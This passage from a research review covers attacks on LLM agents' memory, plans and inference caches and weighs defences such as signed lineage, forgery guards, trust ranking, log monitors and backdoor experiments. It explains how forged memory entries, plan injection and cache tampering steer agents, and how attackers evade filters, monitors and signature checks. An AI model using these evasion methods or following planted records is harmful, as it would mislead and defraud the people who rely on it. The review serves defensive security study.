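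Fine-tuning protected against these attacks much better than warnings did. Patlan and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples that included memory attacks, and the success rate of 121 test attacks fell from 85.1% to 1.7%. The test used only single-step tasks. The training and test attacks were also of the same general kind, so the protection may be weaker against an insider who has seen the training data and words the memory entry differently.

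Some agents keep no history between sessions but still store context within a session, such as a plan, that an attacker can tamper with. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, studied two such agents that browse the web. Browser-use picks each next step from the user's goal and its record of the steps so far. Agent-E has a planner that writes a list of subtasks, hands them to a separate component and reviews the list after each subtask. The attack, which they call plan injection, adds steps to the plan.

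The false steps had three levels of subtlety. A non-contextual step is unrelated to the user's task. A task-aligned step stays on the same subject as the task. A context-chained step leads from the task to the attacker's goal through an intermediate step that looks useful, for example from a recipe to nearby restaurants, then to the user's home address.

Agent-E's planner usually rejected steps that didn't fit the task. In a test with 15 samples per task type, each run five times, unrelated steps never made the agent give a wrong factual answer or leak private data. Task-aligned steps produced a wrong factual answer in 18.7% of runs and a privacy leak in 35.6%, and context-chained steps raised the leak rate to 53.3%. Opinions, which the agent often can't check against a fact, were much easier to steer. Unrelated steps succeeded in 70.7% of runs and task-aligned steps in 94.7%.

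Another test used 45 web tasks, with GPT-4o as the main model. The attacks aimed to send the user's personal details to an outside site. Both agents had prompts warning them about malicious instructions. Against Browser-use, the three attack levels succeeded in 19%, 31% and 63% of attempts. Against Agent-E, task-aligned steps succeeded in 20.6% and context-chained ones in 46%. The planner helps, but it checks whether a step is relevant and cannot check who wrote it.

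These rates apply to a well-placed attacker. In the 45-task test, another language model wrote each false step after reading the agent's output so far. A server administrator who can watch live sessions could do that, but a database administrator who plants an entry months ahead would have to guess what the user will ask.

### Forged records of the agent's own work

Many agents store their reasoning as well as facts so that they don't have to repeat it. If the payment agent's log shows that it confirmed the mill's new account number last week, checking again looks unnecessary. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on these logs called FARMA. The forged entries record safety checks that the agent never made, rather than false facts about the outside world.

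FARMA starts with three forged log entries, then adds ten more, each citing the earlier ones as established practice. It also copies the ten later entries into the agent's general memory. All of them are labeled as written by the agent and as verified. In this system, whoever writes an entry also fills in its labels, so a check that relies on the author label cannot establish who wrote the entry.

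Keyword filters look for commands to skip or bypass a check, so they miss the forged entries, which only report that a check is complete, as a genuine log would. The other defence, A-MemGuard, compares entries with one another and rejects those that disagree with the majority. This works against one false record among many true ones, but FARMA keeps adding forged entries that agree with each other until they are the majority.

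| Agent | Attacker's aim | No defence | Keyword filter | A-MemGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health records | Import patient data without checks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Question answering | Answer without looking anything up | 52% | 52% | 46% |
| Shopping | Buy without comparing products | 48% | 48% | 38% |

Each figure comes from 50 trials with GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B gave the same results on the health-record agent. With so few trials, A-MemGuard's small reductions on the other two agents could be due to chance. Karamchandani and colleagues think the health-record agent did worst because it chooses between two actions and sees no other evidence, whereas the question-answering agent sees two retrieved passages and the shopping agent sees three product listings. They list financial approvals, which are also a choice between two actions, among the decisions that may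 be equally exposed.

The success criterion here is stricter than AgentPoison's. A trial counts as a success only if the agent behaves safely with an empty memory and unsafely after the attack, which excludes mistakes it would have made anyway. But if the attacked agent also started with an empty memory, the forged entries did not have to outnumber any genuine ones. A-MemGuard might do better with a memory that holds thousands of genuine entries, because the attacker would have to write many more forged ones to form a majority.

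The attacker in these trials can write to memory but cannot read it or watch the agent run, and knows the format of the entries from public documentation. Karamchandani and colleagues leave a fully white-box attacker to future work. Their results may therefore understate the threat from a database administrator, who can read the genuine logs and copy their style. The researchers also propose a defence, SENTINEL, which analyses how entries are written.

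### Working memory while the model answers

An agent also has a short-lived memory that no database holds. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. In every layer of the network, each token gets a key and a value, both of them lists of numbers. To choose the next token, the model computes a query from the latest one, compares it with the keys of all the tokens so far and blends their values according to how well they match:

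$$\text{output} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_T K_{1:T}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) V_{1:T}$$

In this formula, $q_T$ is the query of the latest token, $K_{1:T}$ and $V_{1:T}$ hold the keys and values up to that token, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The softmax function turns the match scores into weights that add up to one. Earlier keys and values stay the same as the text grows, so the software that runs the model stores them in a key-value cache to avoid computing them again. The model then uses the cache instead of processing the earlier text again. If someone changes the cache, the model generates its next tokens from keys and values that no longer match the text in the logs.

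Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan (2025), in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, tested an attack they call History Swapping. The attacker can read and write the cache, either in storage or while it moves between pieces of hardware, but cannot change the prompt or the weights. The attacker runs the same model on a different topic, saves the resulting cache and pastes a block of it over part of the victim's cache. The victim had asked about making espresso, and the pasted block came from an explanation of the life cycle of stars.

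The topic changed in 64 of 324 configurations, which covered four Qwen 3 models and varied the time of the swap, its size and the layers affected. All 64 overwrote every layer. The listed settings imply that 108 configurations did this, so the topic changed in about 59% of them. Some answers switched to stars immediately, one switched only after about 800 tokens, and others collapsed into repetition. Even answers that switched to stars often ended with a table about espresso, which suggests that the table was determined early and that the swap left that part of the cache intact.

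Ganesh and colleagues tested a single pair of topics on one family of models, with no tools to call, so their result is far from showing that an attacker could redirect a payment. The experiment does show that someone with access to the server's memory can change an answer without changing the prompt, the weights or the memory store, so hashes or signatures on those three would still match.

An attacker need not even change the keys and values. To use memory efficiently, serving software such as vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, splits the cache into blocks and keeps a table of which blocks belong to which request. If $B$ is the number of tokens in a block and $T_u$ is the row of the table for request $u$, the model finds the key and value of the token at position $p$ as follows:

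$$b = T_u[\lfloor p/B \rfloor], \qquad (k_p, v_p) = (K_b[p \bmod B],\; V_b[p \bmod B])$$

A wrong number in the table $T_u$ makes the model read a block from someone else's request. *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) exploits this with an outside attacker, an ordinary customer whose programs run on the same machine as the victim's. The attacker uses Rowhammer, which reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. If the attacker's row of the table changes, the answer the attacker receives reveals the victim's text; if the victim's row changes, the attacker's text influences the answer the victim receives.

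Most of the experiments emulated the hardware fault by overwriting the table entry directly. A server administrator could do much the same, so these results may be more relevant to insiders than the paper's threat model suggests. In 248 medical scenarios, the victim described symptoms while the attacker described a harmless version of the same complaint. Wang and colleagues counted how often the altered answer recommended less urgent care and still seemed to fit the victim's question. Across seven small models, with five other models as judges, the rate ranged from 5.2% to 41.1%. The judges disagreed considerably, and for one model their figures ranged from 5.2% to 31.9%.

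With real Rowhammer faults, 3 of 10 campaigns exposed the victim's text and 8 of 10 altered the victim's answer. To make the attack easier, the researchers used a kernel module to place the table in vulnerable memory and paused vLLM while they attacked. Without the module, they placed the table successfully in 36 of 302 attempts. An administrator who controls the machine does not need any of these techniques.

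The developers of vLLM and of Sonar, a related program, have written patches that keep a separate record of which blocks belong to which request and compare it with the table before each use. Both patches rejected the corrupted entries that Wang and colleagues tried. This should stop a co-tenant who can flip a bit in the table, but an administrator who can write to both the table and the record could make them agree. (*BadEngram* also alters a memory, but one made of tables inside the model, so it is an attack on weights.)

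### How much inside access adds

An outsider can put false records into some agents' memory without write access. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, describe an attack called MINJA in which the attacker only sends requests, as any user can. The requests lead the agent to reason that one patient's data is now under another patient's number, and the agent saves that reasoning as an example for later. When another user asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves the example and looks up the wrong person.

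Dong and colleagues tested three agents built on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, with nine pairs of victim and target for each setup. On average, 98.2% of the attack requests left a malicious record and 76.8% of later test requests produced the attacker's reasoning. On these figures the outsider does better than AgentPoison's attacker, who can write to the store and knows the retriever. But the two attacks have different goals and worked against very different memories. Health-record agents appear in four of the studies, which makes the differences easier to see:

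| Study | Access | Planted | Success | What counts as success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | Adds records, knows the retriever | 2 records among about 700 | 53.7–68.9% | A command to delete data |
| Karamchandani and colleagues | Adds records with any label | 13 logs, 10 of them copied to general memory | 100% | Importing data without checks |
| Dong and colleagues | Sends requests | 15 attack requests, mixed with 50 ordinary ones | 57.0% and 90.0% on two datasets | Reasoning about the wrong patient or drug |
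| Sunil and colleagues | Sends requests | 2 attack requests, memory otherwise empty | 62% and 52.9% on two models | Using the wrong patient's number |

The last row comes from *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), in which Sunil, Sinha and colleagues repeated MINJA on a small scale. They then put six genuine records into memory before the attack, two of them about the victim. The attack's success rate fell from 62% to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini and from 52.94% to zero with Llama 3.1 8B. The exact drops are uncertain because they used one pair of patients and 50 versions of the attack, and several of their percentages don't match whole numbers out of 50. Dong and colleagues saw a similar but smaller effect on one dataset, where the success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as ordinary requests rose from 25 to 100. On their other two datasets, it stayed above 80%.

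Genuine records can therefore crowd out an outsider's false ones, at least for some agents. Write access probably matters most here, because an insider who can edit the memory store can delete the genuine entries about the mill and leave only the false one. None of these studies tested deletion, because their attackers only add entries to the store.

An insider with write access can also be certain that a record is stored, whereas a MINJA attacker has to get the agent to save each one. MINJA also requires users to share one memory. Giving each user a separate memory would confine the attacker to their own, unless they stole the victim's account, but it wouldn't stop an administrator who can open all of them. The insider can also fill in whatever labels the harness trusts and avoid any filter on incoming requests. But write access doesn't guarantee that the model will act on the entry. FARMA's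 attacker could write anything and still failed in about half the trials on two of the three agents.

The same pattern holds for the cache. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HIJACKKV*, point out that History Swapping needs system-level access and present an attack that works through ordinary requests. Some serving systems reuse cached keys and values whenever the same passage reappears, even after different text. But the cached keys and values also depend on the text that came before the passage when the system first computed them. An attacker can submit a common document, such as a company's FAQ, after text designed to influence its cached form. When another user's request includes the same document, the system may reuse that form, even though the prompt contains none of the attacker's text. The attack succeeded on the first attempt in 94% of cases on average. It requires a system that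 shares its cache between users in this way, whereas an administrator could tamper with any cache they can write to.

### From laboratory agents to deployed ones

Karamchandani and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out long conversations and the variety of entries that a working agent accumulates. Most of the other tests ran soon after the attack. A deployed agent may summarise, merge or delete old entries, which might remove a false entry or preserve it in a summary. These experiments did not measure how often either happens over months of use.

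These results may also not apply to newer models, because the experiments on stored records and plans used models released by early 2025. CrAIBench suggests that more capable models resist false memories better, so newer ones may well do better than 55.1%. But even a capable model cannot reject a false entry that gives it no reason for doubt, such as a plausible account number.

Most of the simulated agents also lacked the controls of a real business, such as a clerk who releases each transfer or a bank that checks the account name against the number. Either could stop the fraud after the agent had accepted the false memory, so a laboratory success rate isn't the probability of a loss. An operator could estimate that probability better by planting a harmless false record in a copy of its own agent, with the real memory store and approval rules in place, and tracking the record through to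 the payment step.

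## Tests of provenance checks and signatures on memory

Signing every record is a proposed defence against someone who edits an agent's memory, but when Ouyang and Hou tested signatures without any record of lineage, the signatures stopped only one of three attacks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, proposes to "eliminate" the poisoning of memory databases by signing each stored item together with its author, its time and a hash of its source. According to *Compaction Laundering* (2026), the 2026 guidance on agents from OWASP, a software-security organisation, also recommends attaching provenance to every memory write. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) say in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that current systems have no robust way to track where their memory entries came from.

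### From a signed entry to a refused payment

Ouyang and Hou's system, MemLineage, combines signatures with lineage. In the example of the mill's change of banks, the payment agent summarises the email and later turns it into an entry headed "current supplier details". MemLineage would handle this as follows.

1. Whoever writes an entry signs it. Besides the writer, the time and the hash of the source, the signature covers the text, a hash of the prompt at that moment, a trust level, and a list of parents, meaning the earlier entries that were in the prompt. A database administrator who relabels outside text as trusted therefore invalidates the signature.
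2. The host adds a hash of the entry's identifier and signature to a Merkle log. This kind of log hashes its items in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on up to a single value called the root. Changing any old item changes the root, and a short list of hashes is enough to prove that an item belongs to the log. To delete an entry, the host adds a deletion notice and leaves the old hash in place.
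3. Each link from a parent to the new entry gets a weight between 0 and 1 for how much the parent influenced it. The simplest method gives every parent a weight of 1. A second method asks another language model to judge the influence.
4. The new entry takes its trust level from its parents, by a rule explained below.
5. At retrieval, MemLineage checks the signature and the log, and drops any entry that fails. It puts the trust level next to the text of the others in the prompt.
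6. Before a sensitive tool call such as a transfer, a gate written in ordinary code reads the trust levels of the entries behind the call's inputs. If one of them descends from an untrusted source, the gate can refuse the call, ask the user, or substitute a value from a trusted record.

The rule in step 4 uses a scale on which higher numbers mean less trust: 0 for trusted text, 1 for text derived from it, 2 for text derived from an untrusted source and 3 for outside text such as the email. For a new entry $c$ with parents $P_c$, the rule is:

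$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p \in P_c} \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau]\cdot \text{trust}(p)$$

Here $w(p,c)$ is the weight of the link from parent $p$, and $\tau$ is a threshold the operator sets. The bracket equals 1 if the link is stronger than the threshold and 0 otherwise, so the entry inherits the worst level among its strongly linked parents. The email's level of 3 passes to the summary and then to "current supplier details". The gate can therefore refuse the transfer even though the agent's signature on that last entry is genuine. If no link exceeds the threshold, the formula gives 0 and the entry counts as trusted.

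Checking a memory entry took about 0.08 milliseconds and writing one took about 0.2, both negligible next to the time a language model call takes.

The checks apply only to entries that retrieval returns, so they do not detect an insider deleting an entry. If the database administrator deleted the mill's genuine entry, the log would still contain its hash, but someone would have to compare the log with the store to notice the deletion, and even then the account number could not be recovered from the hash.

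### What signatures stop by themselves

Ouyang and Hou's main test uses a scripted agent with no language model, and every run gives the same result. A score of 1.00 therefore means that the attack got past the defence in the script, but it does not measure how often a real model would comply with the attack.

| Defence | Planted records without a recognised signature | Poisoned experience records | Laundered summaries |
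| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Signatures and log | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Full MemLineage | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first column imitates AgentPoison, and the system discards the planted records because nobody with a registered key has signed them. In the second, false accounts of past successes reach the agent through a channel it accepts, such as a tool's output or an uploaded document, and the agent signs them with its own key. The third covers the mill's email, which the agent summarises and signs.

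The table's first column shows that signatures alone are enough to stop a database administrator without a key from planting a false account number in the manufacturer's records. An employee who instead uploads a forged letter from the mill gets the agent to sign the false number. Only lineage can stop that, and only if the harness labels the letter as outside text. The table does not cover the head of supplier records, who can sign a false number directly. That entry would be trusted and have no suspicious parents, so it would pass every check in the full system.

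*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tests a memory design that ranks sources by trust. The ranking failed completely once the attacker sent the false claim through a trusted tool. Attack success returned to zero only when the claim kept the low trust of its original source. The conditions were synthetic, and the paper leaves a working method for tracking a claim's original source to future work.

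### Trials with live models

Ouyang and Hou also ran a small test with real models. In one session the agent summarised an untrusted vendor document into memory, and in the next it recalled the summary and could send an email that served the attacker. GPT-5.3-codex sent the email in 25% of 20 trials without a defence (95% interval 11–47%) and in none of 20 with MemLineage (0–16%). GPT-5.4-mini sent it in 20% of 10 trials without a defence (6–51%) and in none of 10 with MemLineage (0–28%). GPT-5.2 never tried to send it, with or without a defence.

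The intervals overlap for both models on which the attack worked. These runs fit the scripted result, but they are too small to measure how much MemLineage reduces the risk, especially since the attack mostly failed even on undefended models.

A further trial used six pairs of banking tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that read hostile text. The attack worked on one pair without lineage and on none with it. Ouyang and Hou then made the agent gullible by having it treat records in tool output as instructions. The attack now worked on all six pairs, both without a defence and with signatures alone, but on none with the full system. AgentDojo has no memory that lasts between sessions, so this trial tests the gate more than the memory.

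Refusing a payment can also leave the right account unpaid. The gullible agent completed the user's original task in only two of the six pairs when the payment was simply refused, and in four when the attacker's recipient and amount were replaced with those on a trusted bill. The benchmark supplied that bill, but the manufacturer would have to take the account number from its own supplier records. If an insider had falsified those records, the repair would put the false number into the transfer.

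### How a chain of summaries loses its warning

Everything after the signature depends on the link weights. Ouyang and Hou work through a case in which the judging model becomes less sure at each step away from the outside source. The weight of the link at step $K$ is:

$$w_K = 0.9 \times 0.7^{K-1}$$

The weight is 0.9 at the first step and falls to $0.9 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.22$ by the fifth. With a threshold of 0.30, that link no longer counts, and the fifth entry is treated as trusted.

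| Steps from the source | Weight of the last link | Threshold 0.10 | Threshold 0.30 | Threshold 0.50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | Warning kept | Warning kept | Warning kept |
| 2 | 0.63 | Warning kept | Warning kept | Warning kept |
| 3 | 0.44 | Warning kept | Warning kept | Lost |
| 5 | 0.22 | Warning kept | Lost | Lost |

A higher threshold lets more through, although it sounds stricter. An operator who tested only one step would conclude that 0.50 was safe. The script set these weights, so the table shows how fading weights would affect the defence, but not how quickly a real judge's weights fade. The simplest method sets every weight to 1. It kept the warning at every length tested as long as the threshold was below 1, and it produced the zeros in the main table. However, it marks an entry as suspect whenever outside text was in the prompt, even if that text had no influence.

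The authors then attacked their own system in three ways, using full knowledge of how it works. Each attack got through under the default settings:

- The agent wrote an entry without declaring its untrusted parent, and no retrieval had just taken place from which the system could infer one. With no parent on record, the entry counted as trusted.
- The untrusted parent was on record, but with a weight of 0.20 against a threshold of 0.30, alongside trusted parents with strong links. When the weight was 0.50, the gate blocked the action.
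- A chain of summaries ran to five steps, as in the table. At one step the gate blocked it.

Stricter settings closed all three holes. They block any sensitive action that rests on an entry without parents, count every untrusted link above zero, and lower the threshold for long chains. The first setting would also block sensitive actions based on instructions the user saved directly, since those have no parents either, unless there was fresh confirmation. No setting can recover a parent that the system didn't record, and a developer who maintains the code that writes entries could keep parents from being recorded.

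The choice of default also matters a good deal with live models. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) probed lineage checks on three models. Trusting by default let through 78% of attacks laundered through the agent's summaries. Distrusting by default stopped all of those, but still let through 74% of attacks echoed by a trusted tool. The paper also offers a proof against relying on lineage.

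### Labels that nobody signs

Storing a plain label for each entry's source would be simpler for many systems, but in FARMA, an attack that forges records of the agent's own work, the attacker fills in these labels. One layer of SENTINEL, Karamchandani and colleagues' defence, turns source labels into suspicion scores. It gives text from tools 0.4 and text from unknown sources 1.0, but anything labelled as the agent's own gets zero, even if it is forged.

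SENTINEL therefore relies on another layer, the Reasoning Guard, which looks for signs of forgery in the entry itself. It uses five signals:

- a source label that doesn't fit the content, such as a decision log from an outside source;
- a claim to follow more earlier runs than the store contains;
- a high density of stock phrases about established practice;
- a claim of perfect success over a large number of runs;
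- an opening that matches the format of known forgeries.

Each signal contributes at most 0.2 to an entry's score, and the guard rejects entries that score above 0.5, so at least three signals must fire for it to reject an entry.

On the health-record agent, SENTINEL cut FARMA's success from 100% to zero with all three models tested. Success fell from 52% to 6% on the question-answering agent and from 48% to zero on the shopping agent. The Reasoning Guard alone was enough to keep FARMA's success at zero on the health-record agent, and removing it from the full system returned success to 100%. The full system raised no false alarms on 326 harmless records, 26 written by hand and 300 taken from the three agents running with clean memories. With that many records, the true false-alarm rate could still be around 1%, and a busy company's logs would be more varied.

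The larger worry is that Karamchandani and colleagues drew up the list of stock phrases by analysing FARMA's own templates. In their preliminary test, the guard gave no significant protection against an attacker who knew the patterns and paraphrased around them. A developer who can read the guard's code would know them too. The guard also examines only entries that look like records of reasoning. A plain line giving the mill's account number doesn't look like one, so a false account number would pass without any paraphrasing.

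Signing the labels addresses the forgery more directly, but if the host signs whatever a plugin submits, a compromised plugin can still get the host to store a signed entry.

### Ranking records by where they came from

A memory system can rank doubtful records lower instead of blocking them. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested this on Aegis, an open-source memory layer from Karunanidhi's own company, and was unusually frank about the product's failings.

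The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the answer to each question in a long chat history. For each question, a language model wrote three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer in ordinary language. These made up 1.2% of the records and cut the agent's accuracy from 85% to 30%. Aegis also screens the content of new records, and in its strongest configuration it caught 83% of the hidden instructions in a separate benchmark. But it refused none of the 360 false records, which contained no instructions. A filter can't detect a wrong number without the right one to compare it with. Dash and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with two other agents, where the best of four detectors caught 84% of attacks with telltale wording but only 42.5% of those without.

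That leaves the ranking. Aegis adds up several scores for each record, chiefly its similarity to the question and the trust of its channel. A false record from an untrusted channel stays below a genuine one only while its advantage in similarity, $\Delta_{\text{sem}}$, satisfies:

$$\Delta_{\text{sem}} < \frac{w_t \cdot \Delta_{\text{prior}}}{w_s}$$

The weights on trust and similarity are $w_t$ and $w_s$, and $\Delta_{\text{prior}}$ is the gap in trust between the two channels, here 0.7. Aegis shipped with weights of 0.15 and 0.60, which give a margin of $0.15 \times 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175$. The false records echoed the wording of the questions and gained 0.32 in similarity, well above that margin, so they outranked the genuine ones. Karunanidhi then raised the trust weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45, which increased the margin to 0.544.

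| Contents of the memory | No trust weight | Shipped weight | Raised weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False records untrusted, everything else trusted | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| False records and many harmless ones untrusted | 31.7% | Not tested | 70.0% |
| No false records, but genuine answers untrusted | 85.8% | Not tested | 4.2% |

The shipped setting made no measurable difference (p = 0.80). The raised setting helped, but only by excluding untrusted records altogether. As the last row shows, when the true answers had arrived through an untrusted channel, the agent found none of them. The 70% in the middle row also overstates the benefit, because the harmless untrusted records in that test never contained an answer, and removing them also removed distractions. Karunanidhi suggests reserving a limited share of the retrieved text for untrusted records, but has not built this.

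The attacker in these tests cannot change trust labels, but a database administrator could if the labels are unsigned. Marking a false record as trusted would make the agent treat it the same as a genuine one, and marking the mill's genuine records as untrusted would hide them from the agent without deleting them.

### Looking for theft in the logs

A monitor might instead watch the agent's log of tool calls for a suspicious sequence, such as fetching from memory and then sending data to an outside address. Leong (2026) tested this in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* and then withdrew an earlier recommendation to use the sequence as a first filter.

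Whether the monitor can detect an attack depends on how the agent reads its memory. If the model has to call a search tool, the log contains the call. If the harness fetches entries and adds them to the prompt, there is no call to log. With GPT-4.1, a monitor flagged all 39 successful attacks when the model called a search tool, and none of 57 when the harness fetched the entries. The manufacturer's agent relies on the harness. Its operator could log the harness's retrievals, which common monitoring standards already support, but someone who controls the logs could turn that logging off.

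Even with complete logs, harmless work can look the same as an attack, because agents routinely fetch an address from memory and then send a message to it. Across 13 models and 4,160 sessions, this sequence appeared in 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless sessions, depending on the model. If one session in a hundred were an attack, 10,000 sessions would include 100 attacks, and even at the lowest of those rates about 2,400 harmless sessions would set off the alarm. Leong puts the share of alarms that would be real at 3.85% at most. Adding a check on the recipient didn't solve the problem. That check alone flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses, and requiring both signals still flagged 45% of them. The sequence would also occur in nearly every payment made by an agent whose job is to look up account numbers and pay them.

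### Finding the responsible record after the harm

Once a supplier complains about a missing payment, the problem narrows to finding which record caused it. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this in two ways and combines the results.

MemAudit uses two tests to find suspect memory records. The first replays the harmful request with one retrieved record missing at a time, and a record is suspect if the harm disappears without it. The second compares each record in the store with those closest in meaning and looks for contradictions. MemAudit gives the first test 60% of the weight and the second 40%, ranks all the records, and removes the most suspect.

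Tan and colleagues tested this defense against MINJA, the attack that plants records through ordinary requests, using two agents and three models. On question answering, removing the suspect records cut attack success from 70% to zero with GPT-4o, from 50% to zero with GPT-4o-mini, and from 70% to 10% with a DeepSeek model. On a shopping agent, attack success fell from 80% or more to zero with all three models. Deleting the same number of records at random made almost no difference. Replay and contradictions were each much less effective alone. With GPT-4o on question answering, attack success was still 32% using only replay and 46% using only contradictions.

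The same GPT-4o figure rose from zero to 34% when the weight on replay was 40% instead of 60%, and to 29% when it was 80%. A method this sensitive to one setting may not transfer well to another agent. The paper also gives two different DeepSeek results for the same share of poisoned records, 10% in one place and zero in another.

The method fails when false records become common. It worked with up to 20% of the store poisoned on question answering and 15% on shopping, but at 25% and 24% respectively, most or all of the attack's effect returned. If five records support the same lie, removing any one of them changes nothing in the replay. False records that agree with each other also produce fewer noticeable contradictions. FARMA is designed to create this situation, and an administrator with write access could create it quickly. Tan and colleagues suggest that rolling back the whole store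 may then be the better remedy.

An insider could also remove the evidence. The search needs the original records, the ability to reconstruct what the agent retrieved, and a harm that somebody has noticed. An administrator who changed the mill's account number before the payment and restored it afterwards would leave no false entry in the store. An append-only log would at least show that the entry had changed, if every change had to go through the log. Provenance can also speed up the cleaning, because an operator who finds one false record can look for everything else from the same source. Munirathinam (2026), who proposes *memorywire* as a common format for agents' memories, reports that the provenance field helped most in recovering a poisoned store.

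### Insiders outside the tests

None of the attackers in these studies has all the powers of a database administrator, let alone those of someone who runs the server.

| Study | What the attacker can do | What the attacker cannot do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ouyang and Hou | Write text that the agent reads, knowing the whole defence | Read a signing key, control the host, change the weights, insert raw entries |
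| Karamchandani and colleagues | Add entries with any label | Read the agent's earlier entries, change the weights or the system prompt |
| Karunanidhi | Add records through an untrusted channel | Raise their trust level, edit or delete other records, change the ranking |
| Dash and colleagues | Put text in web pages, emails and files | Read or edit the memory, change the prompt |
| Tan and colleagues | Plant records through ordinary requests | Edit the store directly |

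FARMA's attacker comes closest to an insider, and Karamchandani and colleagues name someone inside the organization with access to the memory database as one possibility. MemLineage's three most important exclusions are the keys, the host and the model weights.

The head of supplier records could sign false entries, and so could a thief with that person's laptop. The server administrator could use the agent's key, alter the code that checks signatures, or remove the gate. The engineer who fine-tunes the model can train it to write false entries from honest sources without touching the memory directly. Ouyang and Hou accept that their system cannot detect this last case, because the lineage would lead back to trusted text, and they leave it to checks on the model itself.

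An insider could also attack the ranking without adding a false entry, by changing the stored weights that decide which memories come up first. *MutMem* (2026) proposes signing those changes too, which MemLineage does not do.

### Keeping keys, logs and approvals apart

The proposed defenses against these insiders aim to stop any one person from controlling all three of the memory entry, the signing key and the record of what happened. Some of these defenses have been tested more than others.

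Storing the signing keys in hardware is the most developed approach. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) describes a system that generates an agent's private keys inside a security device, which signs on request and never releases them. The system worked with a software stand-in and with a real security chip of the kind found in many computers. The trial covered signatures on items such as code changes and documents, but not on memory entries. Ouyang and Hou mention hardware-held keys as an extension but did not evaluate them.

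A signing key that nobody can copy is an improvement because administrators can't take it with them when they leave. While still employed, however, an administrator may be able to make the device sign a false entry, and the signature will be valid. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* relies on further controls to prevent such misuse. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) puts the keys under a separate program that the agent cannot control, and lets a company require both a hardware key and a person's approval for certain actions. The protection also depends on whose key signs the entry. In an example from *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), the platform's memory service signs a memory entry. Its signature exposes later edits without any need to trust the database, but anyone who can operate the service can produce one.

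Some designs also run the agent inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that shields its contents from the machine's administrator. *The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026) argues that software checks become irrelevant if an attacker can tamper with the machine underneath. It cites a slowdown of about 2% for one large model, but delays of 20–100% if the hardware is badly configured. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) points out that these environments can often prove which code is running but are less able to prove that stored data is the latest version. A server administrator could shut the agent down and restore last month's memory store, with the mill's old account number in it, and every signature would still be valid.

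Copying the log to another party would expose that trick. If the manufacturer's auditor received the log's root every evening, neither the restored store nor a log that the administrator had rebuilt to omit something would match it. MemLineage keeps its root on the machine that runs the agent, where the same administrator can reach it. Ouyang and Hou leave a protocol for several machines to future work and report no results for one. *MemMark* (2026) signs a root for each session and stores with each record the hashes needed to check it, so an auditor can still verify the surviving records if others are missing. However, an outside copy proves only that the history is unaltered, so it would not expose a false entry made through the proper channel.

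For those entries, the remaining option is to have one person propose a change and another approve it. Munirathinam's memorywire implements this. An agent's request to add, merge or delete a memory can go to a reviewer, who sees how it differs from what is already stored, and the new entry stays hidden from the agent until the reviewer accepts it. Munirathinam lists experiments on retrieval, a rogue memory store, compatibility between products and recovery from poisoning, but none on how often reviewers catch a false entry.

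The system can optionally start approving a pattern automatically after a reviewer has made the same decision about it a set number of times, which looks risky against a patient insider. A clerk could submit harmless corrections to suppliers' details until approval became automatic, then submit a false one. The approval step also covers only requests made through memorywire, so a database administrator can bypass it by writing directly to the underlying store. To prevent this, the reviewer could sign each approved entry with a key kept off the server, and the agent could ignore supplier details without such a signature. The server administrator could still remove that check from the agent's code, unless someone else controls which code the server may run.

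## Experiments that plant backdoors in model weights

Signing an agent's memory does not stop an engineer from training a backdoor into its model. Researchers have planted backdoors by adding text to a model's training data, fine-tuning a trained model, and changing a few selected parameters.

All of these methods exploit the way training adjusts the weights to make the desired output more likely for each example. If some examples pair a trigger with the attacker's output and the rest are ordinary, the model can fit both groups by producing the attacker's output only when the trigger is present. The ordinary examples preserve the model's normal behaviour and stop the hidden behaviour from spreading to other inputs. A test without the trigger therefore examines only the behaviour that the attacker tried to preserve.

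### Adding documents to the training data

An attacker who can only add documents to the training data has the least control, because the developer decides everything else about the training. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker must supply a fixed share of the data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the data.

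The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with a passage of genuine text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

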